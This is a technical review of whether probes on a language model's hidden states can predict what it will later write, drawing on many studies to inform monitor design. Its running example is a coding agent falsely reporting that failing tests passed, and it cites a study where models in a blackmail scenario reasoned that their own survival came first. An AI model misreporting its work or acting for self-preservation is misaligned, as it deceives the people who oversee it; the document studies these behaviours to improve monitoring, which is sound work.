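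Next-word prediction seems to leave out something people do at the decisive word. Timkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on the critical words of sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher there, which predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds. To test whether people are slower because they keep fewer readings in mind, Timkey and colleagues took a model that builds explicit structures and limited it to between 1 and 1,000 at a time. Tighter limits mostly increased the predicted delay, but it stayed far too small even when they removed the correct reading altogether. They suggest that people reanalyze the sentence in a separate step.

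Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, got a better fit to reading times by measuring only how far each word shifts the probabilities of the possible structures. One version of this measure is a component of surprisal:

surprisal = change in beliefs about structure + surprise that remains once the structure is known

In the politician example, "was" has a probability of 0.025, which is a surprisal of 5.3 bits. Of these, 3.3 bits come from the probability of the new-clause reading rising from 0.1 to 1, and the other 2 come from "was" having a probability of 0.25 under that reading. A word can also be surprising without changing the structure much, as when "table" rather than "cat" ends "The dog chased the". A jump in surprisal is therefore an unreliable sign that an earlier reading was wrong.

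### Models that revise their earlier states

A restart-incremental model reprocesses the whole prefix each time a token arrives. If it is also bidirectional, like BERT, its state at an early word can change as later words come in. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) measured these changes by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

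In "This is the public service", the word "service" changes "public" from a noun into a modifier. BERT's state at "public" moved by almost 0.41 when "service" arrived, whereas in unambiguous sentences the next word moved a state by 0.34 on average. In garden path sentences, the state at the first verb moved by about 0.15 after the structure became clear. A word arriving four places later normally moves a state by only 0.04 or 0.05. BERT appears to form a first interpretation and then revise it.

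Madureira and colleagues also compared GPT-2's states in ambiguous sentences with its states in versions that an earlier word made unambiguous. The states differed in the middle layers but were almost the same in the last one. In OPT, a similar model from Meta, the difference remained in the last layer. A probe could still tell apart vectors that point in almost the same direction. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that states for different senses of a word become more similar again in late layers, and leaves open whether a probe could still tell them apart there. A developer would have to test probes at several layers to find out.

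Results from bidirectional models can look more useful for monitoring than they are. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, ran RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each prefix of a sentence and recorded how its vectors changed from one prefix to the next. A classifier using these changes distinguished garden path sentences from clear versions with about 98.5% accuracy. Shuffling the order of the changes reduced accuracy to 56%, while tracking only the first word of each sentence gave 97.8%. In a causal model, the first word's vector doesn't change as later words arrive, so the same first-word classifier would receive only zeros.

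Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, modified causal attention so that half of the keys for earlier tokens keep updating as new tokens arrive. Their model predicts text better than a standard model of the same size. The updates change how later positions use an earlier word, but the hidden state at that word still depends only on its prefix. A probe there would therefore return the same score after new tokens arrive.

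### What a probe reads at an ambiguous word

Suppose a developer wants to catch a software agent that tampers with tests to make them pass. The agent writes, "After I edited the tests passed." Up to "tests", the sentence seems to mean that the agent edited the tests. The next word, "passed", shows that the agent edited something else and the tests then passed.

If the tampering reading has a probability of 0.7 at "tests", the best score a probe can give there is 0.7, the probability-weighted average of 1 for tampering and 0 for the other reading. A comma as the next token would raise the correct score to 1, and "passed" would lower it to 0. The score at "tests" is the same in both cases, as with the false report at "all 40 tests".

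A monitor that acts on that score stops an honest report if its threshold is 0.6. If its threshold is 0.8, it misses the confession unless it also reads the state at the comma. If a monitor keeps the highest score so far, a later score of 0 can't cancel the earlier 0.7.

Reading later positions takes little compute, but running the text again takes more. For a response of 1,000 tokens, restarting after every token requires processing 500,500 tokens in total, while restarting after every 50 tokens requires 10,500. A bidirectional guard model could update its representation of "tests" in this way. Song and colleagues also describe methods that give a causal model the same text twice, so that each word in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. In a separate pass like this, the state at the second "tests" could reflect "passed". These methods are for comparing texts and answering questions,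 so their value for monitoring is still unknown.

Gemma's answers depended on almost none of the features that had represented the two readings at the ambiguous noun. A probe trained to detect a reading at "tests" may therefore miss the correction at "passed", so the developer has to measure its accuracy at both words.

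## Deciding whether a property can be known yet

Before training a probe, a developer has to ask whether the property it should detect is already determined at the position where the probe reads. In the unfinished sentence "After I edited the tests", "the tests" could still be the object of "edited" or the subject of the next clause, so even the best probe can only give a probability for each. A probe can detect the words "edited" and "tests" with certainty because they have already appeared. Some properties, such as whether anyone acts on the response, are still undetermined when the response ends.

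### Four kinds of property

Whether the words so far determine a property depends on whether it is a property of those words, the writer's present state, the finished text or the world outside the text. It also depends on whether the user or the model is writing.

| Property | The user is writing | The model is writing |
|---|---|---|
| Words so far (an insult already typed) | Settled | Settled |
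| Writer's present state (an intention to mislead) | The text is only evidence | Settled, if the model has such a state |
| Finished text (usable instructions for a weapon) | Settled once the message is complete | Open while the model writes |
| Effects in the world (someone releases broken code) | Open | Open, even after the last token |

A property that depends only on the words so far can be known from the prefix, because no continuation can remove a word. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this. Its algorithm explores possible continuations of a prompt. When a partial response is already harmful, the algorithm stops exploring that branch and counts all of its probability as harmful. This works only if the definition of harm depends only on the words so far. "You are an idiot" looks like a finished insult, but the sentence may continue "is what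 my boss told me", so the developer has to decide whether quoted insults count.

A finished text can also be hard to classify. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba that label content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. If a complete answer is harmful under one policy but not another, waiting for more tokens won't help.

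A user's intention exists before the message does, but the text only gives evidence of it, however long the message gets. If a tenant who has lost her key and a burglar both type "How do I open this lock without a key?", the model's hidden states will be identical. Asking the user a follow-up question may therefore help more than improving the probe.

The model's own state is easier to detect in one respect, because the model computes it entirely from the prefix, but it is difficult to know what to look for. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models that write out their reasoning before they act, in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone. In some of this reasoning, the models wrote that their own survival came first. When Macar and colleagues removed such sentences and had the model continue from there, the mix of final decisions hardly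 changed. Removing sentences that laid out a plan changed it more. A developer who used the remarks about survival to label a motive would be training a probe on something that barely affects what the model does.

Whether a response amounts to usable instructions depends on the finished text. The user's message is normally complete before the model starts to answer, so what the user is asking for is settled by then, unless the request is spread over several messages. Once a response contains every step of harmful instructions, later text can't remove them, but a harmless response can turn harmful up to its last token. A monitor can therefore sometimes detect harm early, but it can't rule harm out until the response ends.

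Some labels apply only to what the user writes or only to what the model writes. Qwen Team use "jailbreak" only for users' messages, because it means an attempt to override the model's instructions. They classify the model's response by the harm it might do.

A text's effects depend on what people and programs do after reading it. An agent's false report that tests passed does damage if somebody releases the code, but the report doesn't determine whether anyone will. Developers usually have to substitute a property of the finished text that a reader can check, such as "claims that failing tests passed". The substitute is closest to the effect itself for an agent's commands. A command to delete a folder takes effect when the program runs it, so the monitor has to act before then.

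### Outcome probability

For a property of the finished text that is still open, the most a monitor can know is how likely it is. Let Y be 1 if the finished text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome probability at position t is

Vₜ = P(Y = 1 | prefix up to t)

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a half-written response this way because the same prefix can lead to a safe or an unsafe response. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, with Y standing for a safe response.

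The outcome probability of a prefix depends on who or what writes the rest. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of a prefix from the continuations of four models, two from Meta and two from Alibaba. Its example, "To build a bomb, first you must", contains no instructions yet but should get a high score if likely continuations supply them. The same words would have a low outcome probability for a model that tends to break off at that point and refuse. A developer monitoring a particular model therefore needs that model's continuations.

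The agent's report, with invented probabilities, illustrates how V changes. The log shows two failures, and the agent has so far written "I ran the test suite and". The probability that it continues with "all 40 tests" is 0.5. If it does, the probability that "passed" comes next is 0.6. Every other continuation makes the report true, so the probability of a false report is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

| Text so far | Share of runs that get there | V | Error rate of the best guess |
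|---|---|---|---|
| I ran the test suite and | 100% | 0.30 | 30% |
| … all 40 tests | 50% | 0.60 | 40% |
| … anything else | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| … all 40 tests passed | 30% | 1 | 0% |
| … all 40 tests, then anything else | 20% | 0 | 0% |

When the probability of a false report is 0.60, the best guess is that the report will be false, and that guess is wrong in 40% of the runs that reach this point. A reader who knew the log, the prefix and every detail of the model would do no better. Reading "all 40 tests" raises the error rate from 30% to 40%. But the other half of the runs continue differently and leave no doubt about whether the report will be false, so the average error rate across all runs falls to 20%.

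### Why the expected next value equals the present one

In the table, V starts at 0.30 and then becomes 0.60 or 0 with equal probability. The average of the next values is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0, which is 0.30 again. The same is true of any property and any prefix. Some token w must come next (counting the marker that ends the text as a token), so the probability of Y splits up according to what that token is:

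P(Y = 1 | prefix) = Σ P(w | prefix) × P(Y = 1 | prefix, w)

The left side is Vₜ. The last factor is the value that V will have if the next token is w. The sum weights each of these values by the chance of getting it, so it is the expected value of V one token later:

Vₜ = E[Vₜ₊₁ | prefix]

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. Einbinder and colleagues use the fact that V is a martingale. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* for a different quantity, the running total of the differences between the tokens a model draws and the probabilities it gave them.

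V therefore has no trend that is predictable from the prefix. If the text so far showed that V was about to rise, V would already be higher. Einbinder and colleagues warn that this may not hold for a learned estimate of V, such as a probe's scores. Developers can therefore look for a predictable trend in the scores to check whether early scores mean what they appear to mean.

The rule still holds if a monitor chooses when to stop. Zhu and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the average value at the moment of stopping equals the starting value if texts have a maximum length and the decision to stop uses only the text so far. Suppose V starts at 0.30 and a monitor stops a run as soon as V reaches 0.90. If more than a third of runs reached 0.90, the average at stopping would be above 0.30, which is impossible. So at most a third of runs can make even a perfect reader 90% sure that the report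 will be false.

### What a hidden state can add to the prefix

A hidden state might seem to offer a way past these limits, since it comes from inside the program that is about to write the next word. It doesn't, because the model computes the state from the prefix. The proof uses mutual information, written I(Y; A), which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Y that someone loses by learning A. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with probability V is

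−V log₂ V − (1 − V) log₂(1 − V)

In the invented example, the uncertainty about whether the report will be false is 0.88 bits after "I ran the test suite and". After the next phrase, it is 0.97 bits in half of the runs and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.49 bits. The phrase therefore carries about 0.40 bits of information about that question.

Now let X be the prefix and H the hidden state, and suppose that someone learns both, in either order:

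I(Y; X, H) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; H | X)

I(Y; X, H) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; X | H)

Someone who already has X could compute H, and the random draws that decide the rest of the text haven't happened yet, so H adds nothing and the last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line can't be negative. Together, the two lines give

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

This is the data-processing inequality. It also applies to a probe's score, which a program computes from H, so the score can't carry more information about Y than H does.

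Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes this point in words and warns that a probe may succeed by reconstructing the answer from traces of the prompt in the hidden state, even if the model never worked the answer out. Developers therefore need to compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Sion's main experiment tested whether a probe could identify a path that a model could have taken but didn't. The probe was right on 2% of the test pairs, while a baseline using the text and the model's visible choice was right on 19.5%.

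A hidden state can still be easier to make predictions from than the text, because the model may already have partly predicted what it will write. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict how often Meta's Llama-3.2 3B would reach each possible answer from a given point in its reasoning. Probes on Llama's own hidden states had an error of 0.11 (0 is perfect), while probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2 2B, which read the same text, had an error of 0.19. Always betting on the most likely answer gave an error of 0.85.

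Both sets of probes drew on the same prefix, so most of what they predicted was available to an outside reader. Llama's advantage is consistent with the idea that a model's tendencies are easier to read from its own states, but it could also be partly because Gemma is a smaller and different model. The comparison covers only ten mathematics questions.

### When the prefix determines the rest

So far the program has drawn each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities, so a low temperature favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Each prefix then has only one continuation, except when rounding differences change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

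If nothing enters the text from outside, V is always 0 or 1 at temperature zero. After writing "all 40 tests", the agent would write "passed" every time, because that is the most likely next token. Its outcome probability there is 1 instead of 0.60, although the prefix and the hidden state are unchanged.

At temperature zero, the prompt fixes the whole response, and running the model to the end before showing the user anything reveals what it is. But a probe can read only what the model has computed by the position where the probe is applied. "What is 7,391 × 4,682?" has a fixed answer, but someone who hasn't started multiplying doesn't have it. Similarly, the model's internal state at the first word of a long solution may contain nothing about the result. When a probe fails in this setting, either the model hasn't computed the outcome yet or the probe can't read it.

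Changing the temperature can also change which outcome is likely. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a question that required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. When the model always chose the most probable token, it named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. But when they sampled many continuations from the words before the name, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. A developer should therefore estimate V with the settings the service will use.

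Tool results and users' replies make the outcome uncertain again. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) treats the environment's responses as fixed by the agent's tool calls, so only the model's own tokens affect how probable a run is. This suits a simulation that always returns the same result for the same call. In real use, a test may fail intermittently, a web page may change, and a user can reply with anything.

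Suppose an agent at temperature zero always reports that every test passed, whatever the log contains, and 20% of its test runs include a failure. Before the log arrives, V, the probability of a false report, is 0.20. Once the log arrives, V is 0 or 1, even though the agent hasn't started writing the report. Before the tests finish, a probe could in principle detect the agent's habit, which is part of the model's present state, but not whether this particular report will be false.

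### Estimating V by sampling

A developer can estimate V at any prefix by running the model from that prefix many times, letting each run finish, and judging whether the finished text has the property. The estimate is the fraction of runs that have it. The prefix must be exactly what the model would have in its context in real use, including hidden instructions and tool results.

Each run is like a toss of a coin that comes up "yes" with probability V, and one such toss has a variance of V(1 − V). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the typical error of the estimate, its standard error, is

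standard error = √(V(1 − V)/n)

With 100 runs and V at 0.60, the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 0.049. About 95% of such estimates would fall between 0.50 and 0.70. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Finding no cases in a small sample doesn't rule out a low V. If V were 0.03, 100 runs would contain no cases about 5% of the time.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked that real models behave like this. They took 1,000 continuations from each position in responses to two questions, split them into separate groups and compared the groups' estimates. The disagreement shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size.

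The standard error accounts only for randomness in sampling. If the program that judges the finished texts wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a prefix that never leads to harm will get an estimate of about 0.05, and sampling more completions won't correct this. Developers who use sampled estimates as training labels for a monitor pass these errors on to it.

V can also be calculated exactly if the tree of continuations is small enough. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) labels every ending 1 or 0 and works backward, giving each earlier point the weighted average of the values at the points that follow it. For the agent, this gives 0.60 and 0.30, as before. The full tree for a real response is too large to build because each step has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so the method limits which tokens it follows and how far. Its answer is exact only for that smaller tree. *Sound Probabilistic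 Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* instead gives a guaranteed minimum by adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far.

### Where outcomes turn

Bigelow and colleagues used sampling to map how V changes through a response. They started with one response to each question. At every position, they took each token with at least a 5% chance of coming next, appended it to the preceding text, sampled 30 continuations, and recorded the final answers. Weighting the answers by the probability of the token that led to them gives the outcome probability of each answer at that position. One response took about a million tokens of sampling, so the method is useful for studying models but far too slow for a live monitor.

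"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" examines whether single tokens, called forking tokens, can change the outcome of a response. In a question about an actress, the distribution of answers stayed stable for 33 tokens and collapsed onto Mia Sara at the 34th, when the model named her. In a physics question, it collapsed when the model wrote the "9" of "9.8". At that position, "9" had a probability of 54%, and "8", which would have begun another of the listed answers, had 29%. Some forks were harder to explain, such as one in a word problem where the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

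A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of responses to mathematics and general questions, 7% of short stories, and none of the responses to a coin-flip puzzle. The test covered about 30 examples per task and one model that is now old.

In 2026, Bigelow and colleagues sampled 200 to 1,000 continuations per position and found that most of the jaggedness between forks in the 2024 curves was sampling noise. That noise had made it look as if almost every word shifted the outcome a little. With this many samples, the curves became flat or slowly drifting lines with sharp changes at a few points. The 2026 study covered only multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. It also showed that a developer can easily miss a fork by sampling at too few positions. With 30 continuations per token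 tried, estimates near forks were more than twice as far off when the researchers sampled at every 16th token as when they sampled at every fourth.

Forks matter for monitoring because little warning is possible before one. If V is 0.30 before a token and 1 after it, even a perfect reader of the earlier text can give the property only a 0.30 probability. The curves are computed entirely from the texts the model went on to write, so they don't show what it represented before the fork. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may decide what to say as they go. They contrast this with a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" by mistake and is unlikely to change the story to fit. But a model could also represent both endings in advance, with random sampling determining which one it writes, and this would produce the same curve.

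In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied behaviors that a monitor might have to catch, such as complying with a harmful request or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of four models. Depending on the model and the behavior, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behavior in some responses but not in others. The true shares are probably higher, because a behavior with a 5% chance of occurring would be missing from all ten responses 60% of the time.

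In one example, 7 of 10 continuations complied when the response began "Okay, so I need to", and 4 of 10 complied when it began "Alright, so I need to". The standard error of the difference is 21 percentage points, so the 30-point gap could easily be chance.

Effects on a model's final answer are clearer for whole sentences than for single words. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran 100 continuations from each sentence of a model's solutions to ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that chose a plan or went back on an earlier step changed the final answer most. Calculations changed it less, because an earlier plan had often already determined which calculation the model would do. A monitor may therefore do better to check the sentence where an agent plans to hide the failures than the false report itself.

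The change can also be gradual. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 continuations from the reasoning up to the end of each sentence. The wrong answer was bound to become more frequent, because they had chosen reasoning that ended in it, but the increase usually built up over many sentences instead of coming in one jump. A monitor that flags only sudden changes would miss a response like this.

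## Testing whether a model has settled on its continuation

When a language model writes a text, its hidden state could hold more than a forecast of the ending. The model might already have settled on an ending and be choosing each word to get there. A probe's correct prediction isn't enough to show this. For example, a probe might read the software agent's state at "I ran the test suite and" and correctly predict that the agent will claim that every test passed, even if the agent hasn't yet settled on that claim.

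The state may contain a plan, meaning a representation of the coming claim that the model uses to choose later words. It may instead contain something the model computed only to choose the next word, such as a cheerful tone, that correlates with false claims later. Or, as Sion warns, the probe may have reconstructed the answer from traces of the prompt, for example by learning which logs this agent tends to misreport.

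A monitor can use a reconstruction, a by-product or a plan, but they fail in different ways. A reconstruction tells the monitor no more than a good classifier could learn from the prompt, and it may break when the prompts change. A by-product disappears if the agent starts writing in a flatter tone. Only a plan would show that the model has settled on the claim.

### Later words in a single state

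Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested whether one hidden state carries information about words beyond the next one. They used the open model GPT-J-6B, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into a second run of the model on an unrelated prompt, and checked whether that run produced the same words. With a prompt they had tuned for the purpose, the model's first choice for the second token ahead matched the original over 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of which token usually follows which. The test was made easier by giving the second run the words in between, so it had already received "New" when it predicted "York".

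In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why a model's internal states contain information about later tokens. Training normally adjusts the computation at each position both to predict the next token and to help later positions, which read the earlier states through attention. They removed the second influence, so training no longer rewarded the model for preparing for later tokens.

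A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had an average surprisal of 3.28 nats per token after normal training and 3.40 after restricted training, which gave it no incentive to prepare information for later tokens. A model that could not use earlier positions at all scored 5.33, so the restricted model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues use "breadcrumbs" for information that helps predict the next token and also happens to help with later ones, and "pre-caching" for computing information specifically for later tokens. Their models learned to pre-cache in an artificial task that required it. In ordinary language, pre-caching mattered more as models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so breadcrumbs may explain less in today's far larger models.

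### Attributes of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, studied properties of the whole response rather than single words. In eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained small neural networks as probes to predict six attributes from the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The attributes were the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematics solution, the animal in a story, the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would take the factually correct side on a statement. The predictions correlated with actual lengths and step counts, and beat chance on the other four attributes.

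Dong and colleagues call this planning. The probes also predicted the length of a response better than the models did when asked to estimate it. But a classifier that reads only the text of the prompt might do as well as the probes, since a request for an essay clearly calls for a longer response than a request for a haiku. The models also ran at temperature zero, so random sampling could not make the predictions less accurate.

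In two of the tasks, Dong and colleagues tracked the probes' accuracy through the response. It was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this pattern as planning, then word-by-word writing, then a final phase of clearer planning. A longer prefix contains everything in a shorter one, so the text can't have provided less information as the response went on. Either the attribute became harder to read from the later states, or probes trained on the prompt work badly at other positions. Training a new probe at each position would help distinguish these explanations.

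In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) use a linear probe that makes a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold. The probe reads layer 18 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. They used separate examples to set the threshold so that at least 90% of the predictions above it were right. When the probe's confidence is below the threshold, the model writes its response as usual.

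| What the probe predicts | Share of test cases where it is confident enough to predict |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will refuse a request (malicious and harmless requests mixed) | 83% |
| Whether it will decline a question as unanswerable | 44% on one dataset, 15% on another |
| Whether it will break a required data format (JSON) | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Whether it will have low confidence in its answer | About 4% |

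Confident predictions about refusing or declining were right over 90% of the time, and those about the data format were right at least 84% of the time. A threshold that meets its target on one set of examples can therefore miss it on another.

Ashok and May also used 27 datasets on which the model writes an explanation and then classifies a text. Skipping the explanation whenever the probe was confident cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The answer was therefore often predictable before the explanation began. States from the first quarter of the question were almost useless for prediction, and the probe's performance jumped at the last tokens of the prompt. Predictions were slightly worse when the outputs were longer.

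The 83% figure for refusals can be explained without assuming that the model had planned its response. The model had instructions to refuse malicious requests, so a probe can predict most refusals just by recognizing that a request is malicious.

The two studies differ on whether probes can predict from the prompt state that an answer will be wrong. Ashok and May's probes could not, and they suggest that predicting errors takes knowledge the model lacks. Dong and colleagues, using nonlinear probes and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, did better than chance on some of the same question sets.

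### Harmfulness after one token

Whether a response will be harmful depends on the request and on whether the model complies. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts harmfulness from the model's internal state after its first token. It trains a linear classifier at each layer and keeps only the numbers in the state that get the largest weights. It then groups numbers that rise and fall together, averages each group, and passes the averages from all the layers to a small neural network. In one case this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648.

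To create the labels, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B respond to prompts from five collections of risky requests. Three other models judged each complete response, and the researchers kept only the responses on which all three agreed. This removes borderline cases, so the method would probably do worse on real traffic.

The paper reports F1, a score out of 100 that balances the share of cases a classifier catches against the share of its alarms that are correct. ForeSight scored 64 to 79 on Llama's responses and 72 to 83 on Qwen's, and had the highest F1 in nine of ten comparisons with other methods. When trained on one collection and tested on the other four, it had an average F1 of 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen.

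The highest score, 83 for Qwen on a collection called HarmEval, is weak evidence. ForeSight's accuracy there was 98.94%, the same as that of a text classifier with an F1 of only 49.73. These figures fit a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, where the text classifier labeled every response harmless and ForeSight flagged the harmful response and one harmless one.

The comparisons also don't rule out reconstruction. The state after one token reflects both the prompt and that token, and a first token such as "I" may already make "I can't help with that" more likely. Wang and colleagues gave several large models the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response, but didn't train them on these labels. They trained a smaller text classifier on the labels, using the first ten tokens of the response. A fairer comparison would be with a text classifier trained on the prompt plus the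 first token.

They also applied the classifier to the state at the end of the prompt. Its accuracy was lower there, and they concluded that the first token adds information. But they had trained the classifier on states one token later, so some of the drop may come from the change in position. To test the prompt alone properly, they would need to train a classifier on states from the end of the prompt.

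### What the prompt gives away

A prompt-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples and labels as the probe, but it receives only the text of the prompt as input. If the probe reads a later position, the baseline should also receive the response up to that position. A perfect text classifier would always do at least as well as the probe, so the comparison is between practical classifiers. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no reason to think the model has worked anything out.

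Sion's experiments with Google's Gemma-4-31B show how easily a prompt can reveal the answer a probe is meant to find. The prompt described a small network of places, and the model chose between two routes that led to different rewards. The probe had to identify a place on the route the model didn't take, which at first was the end of that route. But in all 300 pilot networks, that place had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it by comparing numbers.

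Sion changed the target to a place in the middle of the route and preregistered the test, fixing the analysis before seeing the final data. The probe was right about both networks in 2% of the pairs of related networks, against 19.5% for the baseline that used the text and the model's choice. Random guessing would score about 2.8%.

A control task tests the probe itself. Researchers keep the hidden states, replace the labels with arbitrary ones and train the probe again. If the probe also does well on these labels, it can memorize them, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the model. Sion shuffled the targets in three ways, and the best of the three probes trained on them also scored 2%.

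A probe can also be too weak. Sion later found that the same probe couldn't reliably identify even places on the chosen route that were named in the prompt, so its failure doesn't show that Gemma had no representation of the other route. A better probe found the target in 69% of pairs, but each network had only two places at that distance, one on each route, so the target could be found by elimination. A control that identified the place on the chosen route and then picked the other one scored 82%.

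In Sion's last design, two places on the unchosen route swap roles, so that a different one leads to the reward, while the model's choice and the list of places stay the same. This time the probe passed two sensitivity checks. It picked out a place on the chosen route from 12 candidates 89% of the time, and it identified how that route continued 76% of the time. For the unchosen route, it was right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the unchosen route reached 70% when the prompt was ordered so that the model's states at the place names could reflect the swap. That result may therefore depend on how the model processes the description of the network rather than on anything it computes when choosing.

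### How far ahead the information reaches

In ordinary text, information about particular upcoming words fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict later tokens in general text. Accuracy fell steadily the further ahead the token was, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

How far ahead a model's states carry information about its output depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. They compressed the states over the whole prompt into one of a limited number of codes, did the same for the final state behind each later token, and measured the mutual information between the codes. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth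 of its starting value by ten tokens ahead, but it stayed high when the models had to find a route through a network. On short routes, the prompt states were more informative about the second stop than the first, which would fit a model that works backward from the goal.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also looked for traces of routes the models didn't take. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate stops in common. When a model had taken one correct route, its prompt states shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, where the model succeeded only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. The prompt also lists the decoy's links, so simply copying the prompt wouldn't explain the difference.

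This is hard to reconcile with Sion's 52%. One possible reason is that the small models were trained only to find routes, whereas Gemma is a general-purpose model. The studies also measured different things, and a summary of the whole prompt can contain an alternative route that a single state before the answer does not.

Stories allow a test over longer distances. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them, or as more than one of these. At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events from the hidden state. For comparison, the researchers trained other predictors on embeddings (numerical summaries) of the same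 text.

In every model, the probes predicted at least the next four events better than a constant guess based on how common each label was. They beat both main text predictors only on the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision (the probes scored 0.64 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect). Without the text predictors for comparison, the same data would have looked like evidence of planning four events ahead. Events were 344 characters apart on average, or roughly 60 words, so the advantage of reading the model's state lasted for a few sentences.

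### Changing the state to see whether the text changes

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the model's internal state and observe the output. Rhyming couplets suit this test because the first line restricts a word that the model won't write until the end of the second. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the next line with "rabbit". In 2025, its developers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

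"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an experiment on a rhyming poem about a carrot. Suppressing the feature for "rabbit" at the line break made the model end the next line with "habit" instead and change the words leading up to it. A similar change at other positions had no effect. When a feature for "rabbit" or "green" was inserted into 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the model was using a plan, because its state at the line break influenced both the last word and the words before it. However, the paper found such features in only about half of the poems it studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

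Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. They then replaced the state at the line break with the corresponding state from a couplet with a different rhyme.

The second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in the other models. Those models used the last word of the first line whenever they needed the rhyme, and replacing the state at that word did change what they wrote. In Gemma, five attention heads (separate units that carry out attention within a layer) accounted for most of the transfer of the rhyme to the line break.

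The main test used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, and Gemma's rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, but the difference between Gemma and the other models is still clear. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used another kind of intervention and, according to Ma and Rui, also found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep relying on the last word of the first line.

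In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the upcoming rhyme can therefore be read from the model's state at the line break, but the model makes almost no use of that information. A monitor could still use it to forecast the rhyme, but editing the state there would do almost nothing to prevent the rhyme.

Jung and colleagues found a similar mismatch between prediction and control in stories. They took the direction their probe used to predict changes between characters and added it to the model's state at every step of writing. In OLMo-3.1-32B, this raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, with some loss of quality. The same method gave no comparable control in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probes had predicted events best in that model.

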